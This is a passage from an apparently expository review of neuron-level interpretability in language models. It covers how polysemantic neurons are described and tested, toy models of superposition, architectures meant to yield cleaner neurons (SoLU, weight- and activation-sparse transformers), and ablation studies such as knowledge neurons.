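| Top 1% | 9 | 100 | 95 | 95% |
| Next 9% | 5 | 900 | 405 | 45% |
| Remaining 90% | 1 | 9,000 | 400 | 4% |
| All | 1.44 | 10,000 | 900 | 9% |

Someone who read 20 passages from the top 1% would find about 19 legal ones and have no reason to doubt the label. But a random sample of 20 firings would contain about two legal passages.

A neuron adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation, so weak firings may matter less. If we weight each firing by its strength, the share that legal language accounts for rises from 9% to 23%, which still leaves more than three-quarters of the neuron's total activation unexplained. The top 1% of firings contribute only 6% of the total because there are so few of them.

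The choice of text can mislead in a similar way. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most activated individual neurons in BERT, an older language model. Different datasets suggested different meanings for the same neuron, each simple and convincing on its own. The researchers attribute this partly to ordinary datasets covering only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. For example, a neuron that responds to both court cases and recipes would look like a legal neuron in a collection of judgments and a cooking neuron in a collection of recipes.

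The same illusion appeared with weighted combinations of neurons, so the problem lies in the method. Researchers who describe learned units from their strongest examples face it too.

### False positives, false negatives and causal effect

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) interpreted the GPT-2 XL descriptions literally. If a neuron is described as representing years, it should fire on every reference to a year and on nothing else. Firing on anything else counts as a false positive, and failing to fire on a reference to a year counts as a false negative. A second test treats the description as a causal claim, so changing the neuron's activation should change how the model handles years.

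Even the descriptions that Bills and colleagues were most confident in had high error rates and little or no causal effect, so a good simulation score was not enough to trust a description.

A high error rate is stronger evidence against a description than a weak causal effect is. A high error rate means that the description is wrong about when the neuron fires, at least if we read the description as strictly as Huang and colleagues did. A neuron with an accurate description can still have a weak causal effect, because other neurons may serve the same function.

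False negatives occur only in passages that don't activate the neuron, so they are especially easy to overlook. Researchers can't find them by reading passages that activate it.

### Sort evals

A sort eval tests whether the passages that activate a unit have something recognizable in common, and it doesn't need a description of the unit. Shabalin and Piotrowski followed a procedure that Anthropic researchers published in 2024. In each trial, they gave a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, ten passages that activated one unit and ten that activated another, then asked it which of the two units a further passage had activated. Guessing would be right half the time. They ran 500 trials for each set-up, using passages of up to 40 tokens around the point of strongest activation.

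In one version of the test, the researchers used the ten passages on which each unit fired most strongly. In the other, they sorted each unit's recorded firings by strength, divided them into ten equal groups and drew one passage from each. They ran the test on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, where neurons matched a transcoder's units only in the version that used the strongest firings.

The second version covers only part of the activation range, because the researchers recorded a neuron pole only when it was among the few dozen strongest of the 20,480 in its layer. The neurons' scores fell even though the test left out the weakest and most common activations.

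A neuron with a few meanings can also do well on a sort eval. If a neuron has five equally common meanings and we draw its passages at random, there is an 89% chance that at least one of the ten example passages shares the test passage's meaning, and one match may be enough to identify the neuron. With 20 equally common meanings, the chance is 40%. The good result for neurons' strongest firings therefore shows that those firings aren't a random mix, but it is weak evidence that each neuron has one meaning.

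Shabalin and Piotrowski adapted the test to look for different meanings within a neuron. They took 50 random neurons from the same layer and up to 4,096 strong firings of each. They sorted each neuron's firings into 16 clusters according to which other neurons were active at the same time. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, received ten passages from each of two clusters and matched a further passage to the right cluster 93% of the time.

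In a harder version, the model had to match the passage to a cluster using examples from the four other neurons most closely associated with each cluster. It was right 76% of the time, so the activity of a few other neurons often indicates which kind of text a neuron is responding to.

A typical neuron's strong firings therefore fall into groups that a reader can tell apart. The groups may still be related, because this clustering method always returns as many clusters as the researcher requests. For example, it could easily split the firings of a neuron for colors into one group about paint and another about the sky.

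### Several descriptions for one neuron

How many meanings a neuron has depends partly on how the describer groups its examples. The three neurons that Shabalin and Piotrowski found while studying the Russian word for "red" illustrate this. One responds to various color words and to "color" itself, so "colors" describes it well. Another responds to "red", "ted" and "teddy", which seem unrelated in meaning but sound alike. The third responds to "red" and "transparent", and it also fires strongly on "display", "visible", "appear" and "redirect". Several of these words are about what can be seen, but it is hard to find one phrase that covers them all.

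Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, allow five descriptions per neuron. They average the neuron's activation over each 512-token passage and sample 1,000 passages from the top 1%, ranked by this average. They then use a separate model to turn the passages into vectors and group the vectors into five clusters. Gemini 1.5 Pro writes a description of each cluster from the 20 passages with the highest average activation.

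One test of a description uses a language model to write ten new passages that match it. The score is an AUC, the chance that a random passage from these ten has a higher average activation than a random passage from a control set of 1,000. Because the test passages come from the description rather than the neuron, this test can reveal false negatives.

The table shows the average scores for 60 neurons in GPT-2 XL. The random descriptions are ones the method generated for other neurons.

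| Description | AUC |
|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues, one description | 0.64 |
| PRISM, one description | 0.75 |
| PRISM, average of five | 0.65 |
| PRISM, best of five | 0.85 |
| Random descriptions, average of five | 0.52 |
| Random descriptions, best of five | 0.65 |

The best of five PRISM descriptions beats the older single description by 0.21, but much of this gain does not come from capturing multiple meanings. PRISM scores 0.75 when it writes only one description, so about half of the gain comes from other differences between the methods. Some of the rest comes from picking the best of five. The best of five random descriptions scores 0.65, about the same as the descriptions that Bills and colleagues wrote for these neurons.

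The score also depends on which model writes the test passages. When Kopf and colleagues used Qwen3 32B instead of Gemini, PRISM's best-of-five score fell to 0.58 and the older descriptions' score fell to 0.54. PRISM scored higher with all four models they tried, but with Qwen the gap was much smaller than the uncertainty in either score. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, PRISM's best-of-five score was 0.71 and its average over the five was 0.52, compared with 0.55 for the output-centric descriptions.

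One of Kopf and colleagues' main examples is a neuron in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL that OpenAI had listed as possibly monosemantic. PRISM's descriptions of it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles before certain nouns. Each description has an AUC of at least 0.98, and the researchers conclude that the neuron responds to several distinct concepts.

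A simpler explanation may be that the neuron responds only to indefinite articles. The words "a" and "an" are common in personal stories and in phrases such as "a dozen" and "an hour", so such a neuron might pass all three tests. The cluster about articles also had the highest average activation of the three. The test can't confirm or rule out this explanation, because averaging over a whole passage hides which tokens activated the neuron.

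PRISM measures how varied a neuron's meanings are by the average cosine similarity between vectors for its five descriptions. Kopf and colleagues checked this measure by asking seven people to describe the clusters for eight units (both neurons and autoencoder features) and rate how similar their own descriptions were. The ratings broadly agreed with the automatic scores. For one varied GPT-2 XL neuron, the average human rating was 0.40 and the PRISM score was 0.38. But the human and model descriptions were based on the same clusters, so both could have left out a word that appeared in all five.

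Kopf and colleagues also wrote descriptions from weaker activations. Descriptions based on the top quarter of passages scored 0.85, the same as those based on the top 1%. Those based on the bottom quarter scored 0.69, close to the result for random descriptions. The test is biased against descriptions of weak activations. A description gets a high AUC only if it matches text that activates the neuron strongly, so even a perfect description of what activates it weakly would score badly. Weak activations may also be harder to describe.

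*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of meanings per neuron vary. One language model lists every pattern it can find in the passages that activate a neuron most strongly, and a second breaks the list into simple conditions. The method then groups similar conditions and treats each group as one meaning. A final model rewrites the description of each meaning over about five rounds, using the correlation between predicted and real activations as feedback.

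Rewriting raised the correlation by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer Liu and colleagues tested. The correlation reached 0.39 to 0.52 in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.55 to 0.66 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.56 to 0.59 in Qwen3 4B. Liu and colleagues say their method outperforms single-description methods, but these gains are relative to the same method without rewriting. The gains show that feedback improves a description, but feedback could also do this for a neuron with one meaning.

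On average, the method found between 4.5 and 5.5 meanings per neuron in the four Llama layers, and between 2.2 and 2.5 in the other two models. These counts come from grouping the phrases in a model's first draft, not the activations, so a wordier draft could produce more meanings. In one example, a neuron has separate meanings for causation and for the use of prepositions, which overlap in phrases such as "because of".

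### What a fair test has to sample

Researchers need more than one sample to find every kind of error. To find false positives, they need firings from the whole range of strengths, including both poles of a gated neuron. A simple random sample would contain mostly weak firings. For the legal-language neuron, 100 random firings would include, on average, only one from the top 1%. A better method is to draw the same number of firings from each range of strengths, report the results for each range separately, and weight them by the range's share of all firings to get an overall figure.

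A random sample of a neuron's firings can miss a rare meaning. If one firing in 1,000 has a second meaning, a sample of 100 has about a 90% chance of missing it. Researchers can therefore use a random sample to estimate how much of a neuron's activity a description covers, but not to prove that the neuron has only one meaning.

To find false negatives, researchers need text that contains the concept and was chosen without looking at the neuron. The text should come from more than one dataset and express the concept in different words, so that a neuron for the word "court" isn't mistaken for a neuron for law.

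Tests of a description also need near misses, which are passages that match it only in part. For their bigram test, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared each phrase with passages that contained only one of its two words. For "social security", some passages would have "security" after a different word and others would have "social" before a different word. A neuron that responds to just one of the words will fire on half of these passages, although it might look like a perfect detector of the phrase when tested against random text.

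Finally, researchers need to know how high a wrong description would score on the same test. In the PRISM experiment, the best of five descriptions written for other neurons had an AUC of 0.65, above the 0.5 expected by chance.

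## Why do neurons respond to unrelated things, and can training prevent it?

Careful sampling can establish that a neuron responds to several unrelated things, but not why. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions, so some features have to share neurons. If that is right, mixed neurons are useful to the model, and forcing each neuron to have one meaning should make the model worse. If neurons mix meanings for a less important reason, such as an accident of training, the model might perform just as well without the mixing. Several groups have tried to train models with cleaner neurons, and how much performance those models lost helps to test these explanations.

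### A toy model of superposition

Elhage and colleagues began by asking whether a neural network can represent more features than it has dimensions at all. Their toy model receives a list x of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability S, the feature sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The model squeezes the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to recover the original:

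h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i. Training minimises the squared error, with each feature weighted by its importance Iᵢ:

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

A feature's importance is how much it helps with the task. For example, floppy ears would be an important feature for an image classifier that tells dog breeds apart.

Without the ReLU, the best the model can do is to keep the m most important features and drop the rest. The ReLU makes another strategy possible, which we can see with two features and one dimension. Suppose the first feature has importance 1, the second has importance I, and each is present with probability p = 1 − S. If the model drops the second feature, it can only guess that feature's average value, and the expected loss is

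I(p/3 − p²/4)

Alternatively, the model can give the two features opposite directions, with W = (1, −1). When only one feature is present, the sign of h shows which one it is, and the ReLU recovers its value exactly. When both are present they partly cancel, and both outputs are wrong by the smaller of the two values. The expected loss is then

p²(1 + I)/6

For two equally important features, overlapping them gives a lower loss than dropping one if each is present less than about 57% of the time. If each is present 10% of the time, the loss is 0.003 with overlap and 0.031 with one feature dropped. Rarity has such a large effect because the benefit of representing a feature is roughly proportional to p, the probability that it is present, while the loss from overlap is proportional to p², the probability that both are present. If the second feature is only a tenth as important as the first,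 overlapping is better only when p is below 16%.

Elhage and colleagues trained many of these small models with different levels of feature sparsity and importance. As these levels varied, the models switched abruptly between not representing the second feature, overlapping it with the first and giving it the whole dimension. The researchers compare this to a phase change in physics.

### Five features in two dimensions

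With two dimensions and five features of varying importance, the model gave the two most important features directions at right angles and dropped the other three when all the features were always present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon with 72 degrees between neighbours. The table gives the coordinates of a pentagon whose first feature lies along the first axis.

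| Feature | Angle | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| 5 | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 |

If we treat each axis as a neuron and apply a ReLU to it, the first responds to features 1, 2 and 5, and the second responds to features 2 and 3. Both look polysemantic, even though each feature has its own direction.

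To recover the features, the model takes the dot product of h with each of the five directions. If only feature 1 is present, with value 1, the results are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU sets the negative results to zero, but features 2 and 5 still appear slightly present. A bias of −0.31 would bring those to zero too, but it would also reduce the result for feature 1 to 0.69. Longer vectors can make up for this reduction. With vectors of length 1.2 and a bias of −0.45, the result is about 1 for feature 1 and zero for the others. Large weights combined with negative biases are therefore a sign of superposition in this kind of model.

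The arrangement fails when certain features occur together. If features 1 and 3 are both present with value 1, the sum of their vectors points in the direction of feature 2. With vectors of length 1 and no bias, the readings are 0.19 for each feature that is present and 0.62 for feature 2, which is absent. At 90% sparsity, any given pair of features occurs together on only 1% of inputs, so this error adds little to the model's average loss.

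### How a real feed-forward layer differs

The two axes in this example aren't really neurons. The toy model applies its nonlinearity to the five outputs and not to the two hidden numbers, so we could rotate the pentagon by any angle without changing what the model computes. In this respect, the hidden numbers are more like the residual stream than the activations of a feed-forward layer, where the nonlinearity makes features somewhat more likely to line up with neurons. Elhage and colleagues also found that networks can compute absolute values while their features are in superposition, which is closer to what a feed-forward layer does, and that both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons can form.

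The toy data are much simpler than language. Their features are independent, whereas words and topics tend to occur in groups. The model is also trained on unlimited new examples. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) identify this as a limitation of the earlier work, which did not cover models that overfit a small dataset.

The largest difference between the toy model and a real one is that researchers chose the toy model's features in advance. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) uses a similar model with 100 features and 20 dimensions. The paper notes that researchers can measure superposition exactly in such models but not in real ones, because nobody has a list of the features a real model has learned. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what to generalize from their results to real networks.

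### Compound words

The best-known evidence from real language models concerns phrases. A model receives "social security" as two tokens and has to combine them to represent the government programme. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs. Most never occur, but there could still be more familiar phrases than neurons in a layer.

Gurnee and colleagues found that many neurons in the early layers of Pythia models respond to "social security", but that each also responds to a range of other phrases. It takes several of these neurons together to mark the phrase reliably.

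| Phrase | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| social security | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| magnetic field | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| trial court | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| side effect | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A later neuron that adds these three activations and subtracts 2.5 is active only on "social security", even though each of the three neurons responds to three unrelated phrases.

Several neurons firing together on "social security" does not establish superposition, because each could have one clear meaning, as in the example of the living female soccer player. The argument therefore depends on the other phrases that activate these neurons having nothing in common. That is a judgment about concepts, subject to the same errors as any description of a neuron.

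The researchers also found that the combination of large input weights and negative biases that the pentagon requires was most common in early layers, where one would expect the model to assemble phrases. This is weaker evidence, since a neuron dedicated to "social security" would also need a negative bias to stay inactive when only one of the two words is present.

The bigram test that Shabalin and Piotrowski ran on a newer model gave similar evidence. Transcoder units usually responded selectively to the phrases while neurons didn't, so something in the layer distinguishes the phrases even if no single neuron does.

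### Other explanations

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) treats dimensions as a budget that training divides among features. We can define a feature's capacity as

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where the sum includes feature i itself. A feature with a dimension to itself has a capacity of 1, a feature in an opposite pair has 0.5, and a dropped feature has 0. In the pentagon each feature has 0.4, and the five capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions. The loss is lowest when moving a little capacity from one feature to another would no longer help, so the most important features tend to get whole dimensions, less important ones share, and the least important get nothing.

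This is more a refinement of superposition than an alternative to it. It implies that widening a layer won't necessarily make its neurons respond to fewer unrelated things, because some of the new capacity may go to features that the model previously dropped.

Polysemantic neurons can also appear when there are more than enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues argue in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2023) that random starting weights will sometimes favour the same neuron for two features, and that training can then strengthen the overlap instead of removing it. If 1,000 features each started on a randomly chosen neuron out of 10,000, we would expect about 50 pairs of features to share a neuron, even though at least 90% of the neurons would have no feature.

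Features may also lie at right angles to one another but not along the neuron axes. Because of the nonlinearity, training favors aligning them with those axes, but this effect can be weak. If misalignment causes errors mainly when two features occur together, and each is independently present on one token in 1,000, they occur together on only one token in a million. Other influences on training, such as noise in the gradients, could easily matter more.

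In some cases the mixture is the natural thing to compute. Suppose a layer needs the product of two quantities, x and y. One way to get it is

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

A layer of ReLU neurons can approximate (x + y)² and (x − y)² with neurons that take x + y or x − y as input. A researcher who varied x and y separately would find neurons that respond to both and might call them polysemantic. But there are only two quantities and two dimensions, so nothing is in superposition.

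A model may also represent information without giving each concept its own direction. The strength of a neuron's activation could carry the information, so that a weak activation means one thing and a strong activation means another. Or the model could use a dense code, similar to binary. Ten neurons that are either on or off can give 1,024 items distinct patterns, and each neuron would fire on half of the items, with no recognizable feature in common. Training is unlikely to produce a code this tidy, and the success of linear probes suggests that models represent much information as directions. A dense code is most plausible where a model has to memorize many arbitrary facts.

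Finally, a neuron may represent one concept that people don't recognise. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, discuss a vision neuron that responds to cats' heads, the fronts of cars and paws. They can't rule out a deep similarity between a paw and the front of a car, but think a simpler explanation is that the network has grouped unrelated features.

### What would separate the explanations

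The explanations predict different results for three experiments. We could look for a rotation of the layer's activations that gives every feature its own axis. We could train a model of the same width in a way that forces each neuron to respond to only one feature, then measure how much performance it loses. We could also retrain the model from different random weights and see whether its neurons mix the same features.

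| Explanation | Does a rotation give clean units? | Do clean neurons cost performance? | Does a retrained model mix the same things? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition | No | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Accident of starting weights | No, if the features lie on one line | Little | No |
| Right-angled features off the axes | Yes | Little | No |
| Dense code | No | Yes | No |
| Single unfamiliar concept | Unnecessary | Possibly | Yes |

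The first experiment is hard to carry out without a list of the model's features. The second is the most practical, but it isn't decisive, because changing a model's architecture can hurt performance for reasons unrelated to its features. The third is easier than the first, but it mostly separates the unfamiliar concept from everything else. Only a few percent of neurons recurred across training runs of GPT-2, which is consistent with most of the entries in the table.

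### Softmax linear units

Anthropic researchers tried the second experiment in 2022 by replacing the activation function. Ordinary functions treat each neuron separately, but a softmax linear unit, or SoLU, makes the neurons in a layer compete:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

The softmax turns the layer's values into positive fractions that add up to 1, with the largest values taking most of the total. SoLU leaves (4, 0, 0, 0) almost unchanged but turns (1, 1, 1, 1) into (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). It therefore weakens a feature spread over many neurons while barely affecting one that relies on a single neuron.

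The neurons appeared much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. Elhage and colleagues point out that this kind of loss is expected if models use superposition. They then added a normalisation step after SoLU that subtracts the layer's average and rescales the result to a fixed size. With this step, models with up to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models no more than 5% larger or smaller.

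Three of the researchers took 60 neurons from each model and read text that strongly activated each one, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and marked it as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest firings. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. Some neurons in early layers responded to the token "die" only in German or only in Dutch, and one in a middle layer responded to numbers only when they counted people.

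In the 64-layer model, the largest, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. With 60 neurons in each group, that difference is about one standard error and could easily be due to chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a large model's neurons may represent more sophisticated concepts, which are harder to recognise in two minutes. A 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but not SoLU scored about halfway between the other two, so the activation function accounts for only part of the gain.

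The normalisation step may also have reintroduced superposition. Suppose that, in a layer of eight neurons, one feature gives the first neuron a value of 4 and another gives each of the first four neurons a value of 1.

| Stage | Feature on one neuron | Feature on four neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Before SoLU | 4 | 1 each |
| After SoLU | 3.5 | 0.18 each |
| After normalisation | 2.6 | 1 each |

After SoLU, the first feature's neuron is about 19 times as active as any of the second feature's neurons. After normalisation, it is less than three times as active, and the rest of the network can use both features. The evaluators saw only the strongest activations before normalisation, so they would probably have missed the second feature. Elhage and colleagues conclude that SoLU may make some features easier to find and others harder to find.

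They later became more pessimistic about their measure, because a change to the model can make strong activations easier to interpret without doing the same for weak ones. One of the three evaluators, who was less willing to ignore weak activations, marked only about 20% of the ordinary neurons as interpretable, while the other two each marked about 40%.

Elhage and colleagues call their results moderate evidence for superposition. The drop in performance without normalisation is consistent with superposition, but they had originally added normalisation because they suspected that the activations were badly scaled. If bad scaling caused some of the drop, the experiment is weaker evidence for superposition than it first appears.

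### Sparse weights

Giving each neuron fewer connections can also make a model's neurons cleaner. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, November 2025) describes OpenAI models in which most weights are exactly zero. After every training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which makes it harder to spread a concept over many coordinates. The researchers also allowed only a quarter of activations to be nonzero.

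The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it with everything outside the circuit fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same prediction loss on ordinary code.

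The circuit for closing strings is small enough to describe in full. Two neurons in the first feed-forward layer signal that a string has opened and whether its quotation mark is double (a positive value) or single (a negative value). An attention head later finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The task uses nine of the main components' 41 connections to the rest of the model.

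Circuit size doesn't directly measure whether a neuron has one meaning. When Gao and colleagues checked parts of their circuits on ordinary code, only some had a single meaning. In the circuits for harder tasks, concepts were often still spread over several units that also did other work, though much less than in dense models. One unit for nested lists took three distinct values, for text outside a list, inside a list, and inside a list within a list. The unit's strength therefore carries information that a description of when it fires would leave out.

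Among models with the same total number of weights, those with more zeros had smaller circuits but worse predictions. Among models with the same number of nonzero weights, larger ones had smaller circuits and better predictions. Superposition predicts this pattern, because fewer features have to share a neuron when there are more neurons. But a larger model also has more possible positions for its nonzero weights, which could improve it without changing how features share neurons.

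Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation for training and use as dense models of similar ability, in large part because graphics processors are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. The models had between 0.9 million and 14.8 million nonzero weights, and the researchers say it is still hard to go beyond tens of millions while keeping the circuits interpretable. They don't expect such models to match the ability of leading systems.

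They leave open whether the remaining mixed responses are a fault of the method. Much wider models might remove them, or a little superposition among small groups of units may be the better way to do the task.

### Sparse activations

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limits the number of active neurons instead. Its main model has 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward layer, 32 times the width of its residual stream. After the ReLU, the layer keeps the eight largest activations at each token, about 0.1% of the total, and sets the others to zero.

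A language model wrote a description of each of 100 neurons from the examples that activated it most strongly. The model then used each description to sort 20 new examples into the ten that activated the neuron and the ten that didn't. A neuron's score is the share of examples the model sorted correctly, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
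| Sparse, eight active | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |
| Dense, same width | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Dense, same prediction loss | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, narrowest | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |

The test shares some weaknesses with other automated descriptions. It favours strong activations, and the examples that don't activate the neuron need not be near misses. But the cutoff is part of the model here, so it doesn't hide weak activations, as a cutoff applied to a finished model does.

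Making a dense layer 32 times wider raised the score by only 0.10, while limiting the number of active neurons at that same width raised it by another 0.20. A shortage of neurons can't be the whole explanation unless the wider model used its extra neurons for additional features. It may well have done so, as the capacity account predicts, but neurons in a wider layer would also still respond to unrelated things if the cause were chance differences in the starting weights or features that don't line up with individual neurons.

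Clean neurons cost width. The sparse model predicts text about as well as a dense model with an eighth as many neurons, so its feed-forward layers have about 21 million weights in total where the dense model's have 2.6 million. This supports superposition, at least in the sense that the dense model gets more out of each neuron. From 35 models of different widths and sparsities, Korznikov and colleagues estimated that

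loss ≈ 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

where M is the width of the feed-forward layer relative to the residual stream and K is the number of active neurons. On this formula, cutting K from 64 to 8 requires a layer only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss. They take this as a sign that larger interpretable models may be affordable.

The formula comes from five-layer models trained on short children's stories, and these models are very different from the ones people use. The stories contain relatively few concepts, such as loud noises and the moral at the end of a story, each of which has a neuron that responds to it in the sparse model. With 8,192 neurons, each layer may be wide enough to represent most of the concepts in such stories. General web text contains far more concepts, so giving every feature its own neuron could require much wider layers.

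Korznikov and colleagues also used the model to study how polysemantic neurons form. They trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers, which had 8,192. The dense layer left about 8% of the variation in the sparse layer's output unexplained. They then measured which sparse neurons tended to be active at the same time as each dense neuron. For a typical dense neuron, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of the total co-activation. One dense neuron corresponded to sparse neurons for "own", "they", "together" and "upon", which have no obvious connection.

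A dense neuron's weights also resembled a weighted average of its associated sparse neurons' weights. The average cosine similarity was about 0.60, compared with 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the associations. This would be hard to explain if the dense neurons had simply learned unfamiliar concepts of their own.

The figure of 150 is less certain because it depends on which neurons fire together. Eight sparse neurons are active at every token, so a dense neuron that responds to one of them will also appear to be associated with the other seven. The same problem affects their finding that sparse neurons which often fire together map to similar sets of dense neurons. Two sparse neurons that always fired together would get identical results on this measure, regardless of how the dense layer represented them.

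The experiment is still the most realistic demonstration that compressing features learned from text can produce polysemantic neurons. Ordinary models, however, learn their features and neurons at the same time rather than by copying a sparse layer, so they could end up with features that fit their neurons.

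## Does changing a few neurons change what the model does?

Even a neuron with one clear meaning may have no effect on the model's output. Suppose a neuron fires on every legal clause, and the model predicts the next word more accurately when the neuron fires. The neuron could be causing the improvement, or something earlier in the network could be causing both the firing and the improvement. The neuron might also write a vector that no later layer reads, or that a later neuron cancels. Activation scores can't distinguish these cases, so researchers also use ablation.

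### Necessary groups and sufficient groups

A group of neurons is necessary for a behavior if removing the group breaks the behavior. The group is sufficient if the behavior remains when researchers remove the other neurons instead.

Suppose a model answers "Paris" only if one layer raises that token's logit by at least 3. Three neurons in the layer each raise it by 2, and the rest have no effect on it.

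| Neurons kept | Increase in the logit | Does the model answer "Paris"? |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 6 | Yes |
| Any two | 4 | Yes |
| Any one | 2 | No |
| None | 0 | No |

Any two of these neurons together are sufficient and necessary for the behavior, but no single neuron is either, so a researcher who removed them one at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) describes groups of units that can change a classifier's predictions without being necessary for them. The classifier reads 9,216 units of BERT and predicts whether a person or an AI wrote a text. For each test, the researchers selected between 53 and 92 of these units. Replacing the selected units' activations with those from another text flipped predictions on human-written text 10 to 16 times as often as doing the same with random units.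 But setting the selected units to their average values lowered accuracy by at most 0.11 percentage points, because thousands of other units carried similar information. Since the classifier is separate from BERT, these results show where the information is available but not how BERT uses it.

### What to put in a neuron's place

The effect of removing a neuron can depend on what value replaces its activation. If the activation alternates between 4 and 6, setting it to zero removes both the constant 5 and the variation around it, while setting it to its average removes only the variation. Later layers may depend on the constant part as they would on a bias, so setting the activation to zero can damage a model even if the neuron carries no information about the input. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) makes the same distinction between zero and average replacement for attention heads. *Extracting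 Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that a circuit needs more components to maintain good performance when zeros replace everything outside it.

The choice between setting a neuron to zero and setting it to its average matters less if that average is already close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) removed the 1% of units most associated with various grammatical rules, using each method in turn. For Llama and four other models, the drops in accuracy from the two methods had a correlation of at least 0.988. The correlation was only 0.54 for GPT-2, whose average activations are often far from zero.

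The average also depends on the text used to calculate it. If researchers average a neuron's activation over addition problems, the replacement value removes information about which numbers the model is adding, but not that it is adding. An average over ordinary text would remove both. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes two other options. Resample ablation uses the activation from a different, randomly chosen input, and optimal ablation uses the constant that reduces the model's performance least.

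### Knowledge neurons

The best-known early claim that a few neurons control something specific came from Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They gave BERT sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is __" and looked for the feed-forward neurons that contributed most to the correct answer. For a neuron with activation w̄, the score is

score = w̄ ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

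where P is the probability of the correct answer as a function of the neuron's activation, and P′ is its derivative. The method raises the activation from zero to its real value in 20 steps and adds up the gradients along the way. A single gradient at the real value could be misleading, because it may be close to zero if the probability has already levelled off.

The researchers worded each fact in several ways and kept only neurons that scored highly on most of the wordings. This left about four neurons per fact, mostly in the last layers. Setting these neurons' activations to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%.

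For comparison, Dai and colleagues repeated the procedure with the most active neurons instead of those with the highest scores. Setting these to zero lowered the probability by only 1.5%, and doubling them lowered it by 1.3%. Many of the most active neurons were the same even for unrelated facts. A neuron can evidently be very active on a sentence without contributing much to the answer.

The 29% drop is weaker evidence that the chosen neurons store facts. As written, the integral equals P(w̄) − P(0), the probability the model loses when that neuron alone is set to zero. The method therefore selects neurons by the effect that the experiment then measures. In a separate test on sentences from the web, the neurons' average activation was 0.485 where the missing word completed the fact and 0.019 where the sentence mentioned only the fact's subject, such as Ireland. But a neuron that only helps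 predict the word "Dublin" could produce the same difference.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, argued for something close to this second reading. They applied the same search to grammar and found one BERT neuron associated with "this" and "that" and another associated with "these" and "those". Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words such as "several" less likely before a noun, and most singular ones more likely. It also made "scattered" less likely, though nothing in English grammar makes that word plural. "Scattered" usually comes before plural nouns, so the neuron seems to reflect which words occur together rather than a grammatical rule.

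The edits also rarely changed the model's final choice. Removing the grammar neurons reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a correct and an incorrect form. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer 1.7% to 47.9% of the time, depending on the model and the dataset.

Niu and colleagues also tested ROME, a method that edits feed-forward weights instead of activations. After one edit, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". Another edit made the model recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". They conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns", not knowledge.

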